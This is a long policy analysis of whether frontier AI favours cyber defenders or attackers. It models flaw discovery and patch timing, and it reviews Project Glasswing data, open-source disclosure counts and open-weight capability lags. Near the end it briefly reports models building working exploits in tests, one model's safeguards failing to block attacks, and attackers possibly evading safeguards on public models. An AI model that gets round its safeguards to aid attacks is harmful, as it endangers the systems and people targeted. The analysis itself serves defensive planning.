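Earlier writers often described the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio of the attacker's investment (A) to the defender's (D), such as three dollars to one. That assumes that $6 million against $2 million has the same result as $3 million against $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe increase both investments at a constant ratio and see whether the attacker's success rises or falls.

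In their software model, success is the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has V flaws and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker finds A flaws. The defender finds D out of V, so the chance that the defender has missed any particular one is (V − D)/V. This gives

E[S] = A × (V − D)/V

for efforts up to V, where there is nothing left to find. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

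| Flaws each side finds | Flaws both find | Flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 56.25 | 18.75 |
| 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Rescorla described this situation. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds, and more searching by both leaves the attacker fewer flaws to use.

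The early advantage for attackers comes from their own extra effort. If the attacker's effort stays the same, more defensive searching always helps. For example, if the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender goes from finding 10 to finding 20, the number of flaws known only to the attacker falls from 45 to 40. The model therefore gives a reason to keep a new search tool from attackers early on, but no reason to keep it from defenders.

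Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same reversal in ground invasions. A small army defending a long border leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate, but a large enough army can cover the whole border. The reversal occurs only if defenders can cover nearly every point of attack and full cover at a point stops the attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition, because interceptors would hit each other if a ship launched enough to fill every path. In that case, growth favours the attacker at every scale.

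The software model also assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of discoveries grows in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic mechanism still works if discoveries overlap more or extra effort yields less and less.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. If defenders fix only a share s of the flaws they find, the formula becomes A × (1 − s × D/V). When that share is 80%, equal growth favours attackers until each side has found about 62 of the 100 flaws, and 20 usable flaws remain even after both have found everything. When it is half or less, equal growth keeps giving attackers more usable flaws until both sides have found all 100. AI that finds flaws faster than people can repair them could have this effect.

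### Do two users of the same model find the same flaws?

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, and that greater overlap would favour defenders. Ozment's dissertation also lists the use of similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, the overlap could be much larger than any of the rates for human researchers in the table. If each side finds 10 of a program's 100 flaws through unrelated searches, nine of the attacker's flaws remain unknown to the defender. If a shared model leads both sides to six of the same flaws, only four remain unknown. With r at 60%, fixing the 800 flaws in the first example would avoid $480 million of harm before subtracting the cost of disclosure.

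But two users of the same model may search differently. They can give it different instructions, point it at different parts of a program or run it for different lengths of time. A vendor can give it the original source code, while an outsider may have only the finished product. Attackers also have a reason to look where defenders have not. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* on Schneier on Security, expects AI to clear away the obvious flaws first, which would make the subtle ones more valuable to attackers.

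Human rediscovery rates cannot show which effect is larger. A direct test would give two separate teams the same model and program but unequal budgets, then count the flaws that both found. Suppose a defender finds 50 flaws and an attacker with more computing power finds 200, including 45 of the defender's. Then 90% of the defender's fixes would take a flaw away from the attacker, but the attacker would still have 155 others.

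High overlap between searches can also make a program look safer than it is. If two independent searches each find 50 flaws, and 25 of those flaws appear in both, the program probably has about 100 flaws (50 × 50 ÷ 25). But two searches with the same model may have 25 in common because both miss the same difficult flaws. In that case the true total is higher, and a better model could find the rest.

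Overlap also affects how far defence can lower net harm. If only people with the model could have found a flaw, fixing it prevents harm that the model would have added, so the fix can reduce the net harm from that flaw to zero at best. To bring net harm below zero, defenders must also fix flaws that attackers would have used without AI.

### New flaws from AI-written code

Defenders can exhaust the pool of software flaws only if they fix flaws faster than programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the long-run advantage for defence depends on this condition. It was already hard to meet when humans wrote the code. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. AI can now write large amounts of code quickly. Schneier judges that the software it produces for people on demand is generally full of flaws, because the models write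 insecure code and many of their users don't understand security. This is his expert opinion, and he gives no measured flaw rate. He also thinks the models are improving.

Flaws in new code can outweigh the benefit of better searching. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year and defenders fix half of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 200, where the 100 additions match the 100 repairs. Now suppose AI triples the additions to 300 and lets defenders fix three-quarters of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 400, twice as many as before, even though defenders fix three times as many flaws each year.

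Whether a larger pool of flaws means more harm depends on where the flaws are. Schneier points out that outsiders usually can't examine a program that AI has written for one person or company, and that some of these programs will exist only briefly. Both r and h may be low for flaws in these programs. They rise if people upload the code to shared libraries, where attackers can study it and one flaw can affect many users.

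AI can also check code before release, which Schneier expects to become a normal part of software development. Flaws are easiest to fix at this stage. No user has to install a patch, and attackers have no earlier public version to compare with the corrected one, so the disclosure cost L is close to zero. Old software doesn't get this benefit, and many connected devices have no security team to update them or cannot be patched.

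A full comparison of harm with and without AI has to include attacks that exploit flaws in AI-written code. An estimate that counts the flaws AI helps fix, but not the ones it adds, will overstate the defensive benefit. If a model finds a flaw in code it wrote, the repair only undoes harm AI introduced, but a count of fixed flaws would include it as a gain.

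## What Project Glasswing shows about harm prevented

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access at launch. IBM joined in May, and roughly 150 more organisations followed on 2 June.

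For some months, a group of defenders had a model that attackers lacked. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London uses this gap to measure the effect of access to the model on how many flaws firms disclosed, how fast they fixed them and how often attackers exploited them.

### Firms with and without access

Mosk uses public records of about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all of them have a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a publicly disclosed flaw. The treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could join the programme, whereas many other firms may have joined in June. The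 Chinese firms also make products similar to those of the treated group, such as operating systems, phones and network equipment.

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosures at the Glasswing firms with the change at the Chinese firms over the same period. Comparing the Glasswing firms alone before and after April would attribute the effects of everything else that changed that spring to Mythos. If disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half at the Chinese firms, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5). This estimate is valid only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without access. The evidence supports this assumption, because disclosures in the two groups had not diverged significantly before March, when partners began using the model, and repeating the analysis with a pretend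 launch date one year earlier shows no effect.

On this comparison, access raised disclosures by about 120%. The average Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more. High-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled, so the increase was not mainly in trivial flaws. The firms were also not clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

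The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, which varies with the comparison.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | 120% |
| Only the 27 large Chinese technology firms that Mosk identifies by name | about 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
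| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |

The 63% figure is lower because the Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either, so part of the 120% may come from those models. The 40% figure covers only the first two months after launch, and its comparison group seems to include at least one firm that had the model. Mosk treats the internet services company Cloudflare as having no access before June, but Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes bugs that Cloudflare had already found with Mythos. If other firms in that group had access too, the comparison understates the effect.

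An estimate of the benefit of Mythos should not treat every additional disclosure as a flaw that Mythos found, because researchers without access to it also found more flaws. The firms' own security teams, which had Mythos, went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32, roughly a third of the total rise. Individual outside researchers with no stated employer, who did not have Mythos, went from 11 to 33. Some of them were probably using public AI models.

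### Repair times and outside researchers

Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk checks this using the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors and records how long each fix takes. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms were no slower than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also looks at Linux distributions, the groups that package the Linux operating system and pass fixes on to users. Their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw stayed at one day.

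Both measures cover only disclosed flaws, and a firm that finds more than it can handle may leave the rest undisclosed. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the programme's first month or so. Mosk's estimate implies around 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is large enough that many flaws were probably undisclosed and awaiting repair.

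The programme also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Mosk follows 7,237 researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. The researchers were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they had not given up.

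Finding a flaw with the model adds little protection if an outside researcher would soon have reported it anyway. But that researcher may now find a flaw elsewhere that would otherwise have stayed open. The loss from this overlap looks small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw every two years, or roughly 40 fewer a month in total, against 470 extra disclosures. Part of that fall may reflect a trend that began before the launch.

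### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but not a smaller number

Mosk tracks what attackers did using two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the security company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards the share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a drop of about two-thirds. The share can fall this far even if the programme prevents no attacks, so the drop doesn't show that it prevented two-thirds of them.

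Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then get a better search tool and disclose 2,800 flaws over the next period. If attackers were never going to use the 1,800 extra flaws, they still exploit 14, which is now 0.5% of the total. The share has fallen by 0.9 percentage points because the firms disclosed more flaws.

The real counts follow this pattern. Mosk compares the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms only with the number at the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Attackers exploited just eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The table uses his totals for the Glasswing firms.

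| Glasswing firms | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed a month | 343 | 675 |
| Number of these exploited within three months | about 6.5 | about 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The larger denominator alone cuts the share by about half. Mosk estimates a somewhat larger fall, again about two-thirds, because his estimate also reflects changes at the comparison firms and adjusts for the type and severity of flaws. He attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", partly because there are only 13 treated firms.

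An unchanged number is also weak evidence, because so few flaws were exploited that the 95% confidence interval for the change over three months runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. The data are consistent with the programme having prevented half of all exploitation at these firms, or none.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that were zero-days, meaning attackers were already exploiting them on the day of disclosure, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the non-Chinese ones. This would happen if defenders were finding flaws before attackers could, but it would also happen if defenders had prevented nothing. Many zero-days are discovered because somebody notices an attack, whereas flaws found by scanning code are usually ones that nobody has been caught using. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the zero-day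 share almost automatically.

The better test is whether the number of zero-days fell, and it did not change detectably. Mosk points out that a fall might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the April to September zero-days before the launch. The 13 firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. He concludes that attackers were not using the extra flaws. Finding such flaws is necessary for getting ahead of attackers, but it does not show that defenders did so. The paper's abstract is less careful, since its claim that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them" suggests that attackers would have exploited them.

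The results on exploitation are more useful for estimating the harm from disclosure. Mosk finds that public exploit code for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. A widely used scoring system also rated the new flaws as just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Yet he finds no evidence that attackers used more of them. One explanation he offers is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws available. If that is right, disclosing more flaws may add little harm, but patching them may also prevent less harm, because attackers who already have more flaws than they can use may respond to a patch by switching to another flaw.

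### Why the study does not count attacks averted

Catalogues do not record attacks that never happened. Counting averted attacks would require knowing which repaired flaws attackers would have found, and Mosk's comparison cannot identify them. The comparison could in principle detect a fall in the total number of exploited flaws, but so far only a very large one.

The number of exploited flaws is also an imperfect measure of harm. The catalogues count a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or a hundred thousand, so the count would stay the same even if early repairs halved the number of victims per flaw. The catalogues also date exploitation from when it became publicly known, so a stealthy intrusion may appear late or never. The Glasswing firms' own teams detect some of this exploitation.

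Mosk also cannot see whether users installed the patches. He measures how quickly vendors and Linux distributions made patches available, but a patch protects a machine only once it is installed.

The comparison also has the wrong baseline for a full estimate of net harm. The Chinese firms had their own AI tools, so the study measures what Mythos adds to those tools, not what AI adds in total. As the earlier examples showed, a defence's value against attackers without AI can be very different from its value against attackers with it. Project Glasswing tested defence against attackers who did not have Mythos, while an estimate for a public release needs to assume that they do.

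### Open-source flaws found and fixed

Anthropic has also searched open-source projects itself, using Mythos and other Claude models, and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines "candidates", the first count, as all distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. External security companies review some candidates, and Anthropic reports the confirmed ones to each project's maintainers. It sends some others to maintainers without a review.

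The table compares the latest figures with those from May. The May counts of reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), written for a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

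By November, reviewers had checked 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them (94%) to be real. The work that follows the search is therefore a bigger obstacle than false alarms. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Timing also partly explains the low share, since vendors conventionally get 90 days before details become public and 3,491 of the reports went out after 22 May.

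Critics think the counts make the programme look more successful than it is. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked readers to trust figures without the details behind them. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, in which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed, about a third of the dashboard's 629. Depending on which figure is right, maintainers have so far patched between 4% and 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check its count against the ledger.

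The ledger also shows why finding a confirmed flaw may prevent no harm. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 are duplicates. Some of these may be flaws that other people had already found, in which case the model contributed little to fixing them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier analysis for the same company, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. It also found that, where both had rated severity, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. An estimate of harm prevented based on Claude's ratings would therefore start too high.

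VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%), including a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let strangers read a site's database. VulnCheck takes the low rate as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. That may be true, but many of these flaws have been public for only a few months, and the rate would also be low if defenders had patched them before attackers could use them.

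### Mozilla, Cloudflare and curl

Companies that repair their own code have moved faster than volunteers. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times the number it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, so these repairs probably reached users quickly. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* recounts Mozilla's argument that AI could end the era of zero-days. The number of zero-days at the 13 Glasswing firms has stayed flat, which does not yet support that hope, though Mozilla is not one of those firms.

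Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of high or critical severity, and its team judged the false alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Anthropic does not say how many of the bugs Cloudflare fixed. Almost none of this work appears in public records. Mosk's data include no published flaws for Cloudflare in April or May and about one a month from June to September. A company that runs software on its own machines can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and no user has to install a patch. A study of public disclosures leaves out these fixes, which could be among the programme's most valuable because they take effect everywhere at once and attackers learn nothing from them.

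The result was much more modest for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and is built into a vast number of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published in May, the project's lead developer reported that a scan of 178,000 lines of code had turned up five suspected vulnerabilities, but only one was confirmed, and its severity was low (Stenberg, 2026). Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. Stenberg suspected that the excitement about the model was mostly successful marketing. Curl had already been through years of automated testing and several paid audits, so defenders may have already found most of its vulnerabilities, as in the well-maintained software discussed earlier.

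Later events make that explanation less convincing. In October, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the next version would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough for the project to bring the release forward. Unless most of these were introduced over the summer, the May scan missed them. Finding few flaws in one search is poor evidence that a program has few left.

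curl then joined OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects that ask for it, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By 6 November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck looked at 34 of the reports and found that the project had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet ruled on the other nine. A bug can be worth fixing even if an attacker can't use it. Even if the project confirmed all nine undecided reports, counting all 34 as vulnerabilities would more than double the true number.

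The gap between Mozilla's 271 fixes and curl's one is plausible, because Firefox is a far larger program that constantly handles hostile web pages, and the two projects had different histories of testing. Because results vary this much, one partner's figure cannot be used to estimate the others'. Companies also have more reason to publicise many fixes than a few, so the published examples probably overrepresent successes.

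### Which parts of the estimate are known

The earlier formula for harm prevented was (F × s × r × h) − L. The Glasswing data provide values for some of these terms but not others.

| Term | What the data supply | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| F, flaws found | About 470 extra disclosures a month at 13 firms; 6,009 confirmed flaws in open-source software | Flaws that firms have not published, or have repaired without publishing |
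| s, share fixed | All 271 at Mozilla; at most 12% of open-source reports so far | How many users installed the patches |
| r, probability that an attacker would have found and used the flaw | No direct measurement | The rate for attackers with a comparable model |
| h, harm per exploited flaw | Severity ratings, on which Claude and maintainers often disagree | Number of victims and size of their losses |
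| L, harm from disclosure | No detectable rise in exploited flaws within three months | Moderate increases, and attacks that came later |

The data allow a rough ceiling for r. Attackers eventually exploited 221 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms published in the 27 months before the launch, or about eight a month. The extra repairs cannot prevent more exploitation than would have happened without them. So if the firms keep disclosing and repairing 470 extra flaws a month while attackers keep using their old tools, in the long run the repairs can stop at most about eight flaws a month from being exploited, which is fewer than 2% of the repairs. The true figure could be far lower. The ceiling applies to the number of flaws, not to losses, since one exploited flaw can cost billions.

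The ceiling no longer applies once attackers get a model like Mythos, because they could then exploit many flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. The same 470 repairs might then keep dozens of flaws a month from being exploited, instead of eight. Most of Project Glasswing's value probably depends on that later period, which the data do not cover.

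## Timing: head starts, patch delays and uneven coverage

The repairs from Project Glasswing protect people only if users install them before attackers get a comparable model. An annual estimate of net harm doesn't show whether that happened, because it combines the months when attackers have a new tool and few targets are ready with the later months when defenders have caught up. A year with no net harm could consist of three disastrous months and nine good ones. Savings in the good months don't help a patient who died because ransomware had closed the hospital. A burst of attacks may also do more damage than the same attacks spread over a year, because the victims compete for the same few recovery specialists.

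### Net harm month by month

A better estimate works out net harm for each month and then adds up the months. It needs two curves. The attackers' curve, x(t), is the share of capable attackers who have the model in month t. The defenders' curve, c(t), is coverage, the share of targets, weighted by the harm at stake, on which an AI-assisted defence is in place. Let B be the monthly harm without AI, and let G be the harm the model would add each month if every capable attacker had it and no target had the defence. Then

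Net harm over T months = Σ ( [B + G × x(t)] × [1 − c(t)] − B )

where the sum runs from month 1 to month T. This is the earlier formula, H₀ × (ad − 1), except that the attackers' multiplier a and the defenders' multiplier d now change every month. During a head start, c(t) rises while x(t) is still zero. The formula also works in biology, where coverage depends on how soon a warning or a vaccine arrives.

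As a first example, suppose there is no ordinary crime (B = 0) and attackers with the model cause 10 units of harm a month when every target is unprotected. Once defenders have the model, the unprotected share halves every three months. If attackers get the model on the same day, harm starts at 10 units a month and falls to 5 after three months and 2.5 after six. Integrating this rate over time gives total harm of 10 × 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 43 units. If defenders get the model six months before attackers, only a quarter of the targets are still unprotected when the attacks begin, and the total is about 11 units.

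| Unprotected share halves every | Total harm, no head start | Total harm, six-month head start | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| 12 months | 173 | 122 | 51 |

If the unprotected share halves every k months and the head start lasts L months, total harm is (10 × k ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−L/k). The proportion of harm avoided depends only on L ÷ k. A six-month head start avoids 75% of the harm if the unprotected share halves every 3 months, but only 29% if it halves every 12 months.

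The head start nevertheless avoids more harm in absolute terms in the slow case, 51 units against 32. Keeping attackers out for six months can avoid at most 60 units, and it comes closest to that when almost no targets are protected during those months. A developer who judged head starts by units avoided would therefore rate them highest where defenders made the least use of them. Faster coverage avoids more harm than the head start in this example, since cutting the halving time from 12 months to 3 avoids 130 units even if attackers get the model immediately.

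### How the time horizon changes the sign

The same defences also reduce ordinary crime. Suppose ordinary crime causes 2 units of harm a month without AI (B = 2), and that the defences work equally well against attackers with and without the model. The table shows cumulative net harm from the day defenders get access.

| Halving time and head start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
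|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, no head start | 25 | 4 | −20 |
| 3 months, six-month head start | −8 | −29 | −53 |
| 12 months, no head start | 80 | 108 | 110 |
| 12 months, six-month head start | 29 | 57 | 59 |

In the top row, there is substantial net harm over one year but a net benefit over three, with the total crossing zero after about 26 months. The two-year total is only 4 units of net harm because 23 units of savings over the last eighteen months offset most of the 27 units of harm added in the first six. With slow coverage and no head start, there is net harm for more than eight years.

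A developer who favours release could choose a three-year horizon and a critic could choose one year, and both could calculate correctly. The longer horizon includes later savings, which should count if they occur, but it relies on the months that are hardest to forecast, when newer models will probably have replaced the one under review. It is safer to publish the running total for every month, along with its peak, which in the top row is about 28 units in the eighth month. A limit on harm could then apply to the peak as well as to the final total.

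### How soon attackers use a flaw

Most evidence on attackers' speed concerns the gap between a patch or public disclosure and the first known attack. Google's threat researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average is negative because it includes zero-days. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and a second flaw 16 days after its patch, the average is −7 days, but prompt patching would still protect people from the second attack.

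Little of that change is due to AI. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates breaches for its clients. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

Figures for 2026 are more dramatic but less reliable. According to The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026), the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, puts the average time to exploitation at less than 24 hours, down from about 53 days in 2024. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) points to doubts about the data's relevance. The clock counts only flaws that attackers are publicly known to have exploited, as Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a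 single day* explains, so it leaves out the large majority that nobody attacks.

Recent averages are also too low because they leave out flaws that attackers have yet to exploit. If attackers first exploit a June 2026 flaw in 2027, for example, the 2026 average will rise only then. In the clock's figures, none of this year's exploited flaws went unused for more than six weeks, compared with about 24% of last year's. The missing late cases would produce this pattern even if attackers had not become faster.

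Controlled tests give better evidence of what AI can do. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches and the model built working exploits for eight. The first took less than an hour, when the Firefox release containing that fix was still 18 days away. The model also gained full control of Windows through eight of 21 flaws, at about $2,000 each. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards on, also built exploits, but fewer. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a researcher describes using Claude to attack a flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, 51 minutes after its patch appeared. A person had to step in when the model got stuck, and the researcher estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. In both tests the exploit was only the first step, since a criminal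 also has to find victims, get in unnoticed and profit from the intrusion.

Real attacks can be just as fast. Attackers were trying to exploit PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in the web programming language PHP, 19 minutes after its disclosure in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* dates one attempt to 17 October, four days before the patch, so installing the patch faster would not have helped against it.

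Attackers can also find new flaws with AI. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had built an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the campaign, while Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented it. An estimate of net harm should not count a failure caused by the attackers' errors as a defensive benefit. This single case shows that x(t) was above zero by May, but not how far above.

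### How soon defenders install a fix

The best-known figures on patching come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so its data predate Mythos. SecurityWeek reports that organisations fully patched 26% of the flaws CISA lists as known to have been exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to patch fully rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting flaws became the most common way into a network, accounting for 31% of breaches.

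Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the trend to AI, which it claims has cut the time defenders have to respond from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the study's researchers blame the failure to keep up with patching more than they blame AI. The typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before. Programmes like Glasswing, whose members roughly doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, add to that workload even when they find flaws before attackers do.

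Other data give quite different times. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, based on records of individual repairs that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. This is probably shorter than 43 days because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, whereas an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when every affected machine is fixed. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 for others (Infosecurity Magazine, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Among customers of the security-testing company Synack, the average fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025 (Help Net Security, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026). Companies that pay for regular testing are likely to be better than most at fixing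 the flaws it finds.

The 87-day median is close to the three-month halving time in the fast example, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest half took. Abbasi reports that 35% of the instances of known exploited flaws in 2025 were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaws (up from 27% in 2024). If repairs had continued at the pace of those 28 days, the open share would have halved about every 18 days, and only around 0.1% would have remained after six months. Instead, about 9% stayed open with no prospect of repair soon.

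Such a tail can cause more harm than everything before it. If 9% of the harm at stake in the fast example falls on targets that never get protection, total harm over five years without a head start rises from 43 units to about 93. With a six-month head start, the total is still 58, because the head start does almost nothing for targets that will not use it.

A head start can also run out before the fixes reach anyone. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026), the software company Chainguard says it has collected more than 40,000 findings since June 2026 and produced more than 2,000 patches, but planned to publish the first 50 or so only on 28 September. It identifies responsible disclosure as the bottleneck, rather than writing fixes. All the patches in this first batch concern flaws that are absent from the current version of the software, sometimes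 because they were fixed years ago, but old versions are still widely used. If the first four months of a six-month head start pass before any fixes are published, defenders have only two useful months, and harm in the fast example is 27 units instead of 11.

Patching times understate coverage because an organisation that cannot install a patch today may still be able to switch off the affected feature or block access to it. The SC Media column argues that such a system should count as mitigated, not simply as unpatched. Detection can also limit the damage, if somebody acts on it. When AI agents attacked a Dutch vulnerability-disclosure institute in September 2026, defenders detected them after 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain the attack, according to the analysis reported in Infosecurity Magazine. A model that detected the attack in one minute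 would have made almost no difference.

### How long a head start can last

A developer controls who uses a model on its own computers, but not when somebody else publishes the weights of a similar one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). That was down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

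AISI reached this figure by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. On 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a particular flaw, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack.

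In the fast example, where coverage spreads quickly, a seven-month head start leaves about 9 units of harm and a four-month one leaves 17. In the slow example, where coverage spreads slowly, the figures are 116 and 137. Shortening the head start therefore nearly doubles the harm in the fast example but adds less than a fifth in the slow one.

The lag may have been longer for Mythos. Four to seven months after the Glasswing launch would be August to November 2026, but AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. The open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained well behind the leading US models, and its safeguards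 did not block attacks.

For planning purposes, the open-weight lag is closer to a maximum head start than to an expected one, because attackers may get the capability sooner by stealing a model or evading the safeguards on a public one. Downloadable weights can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable on these tests.

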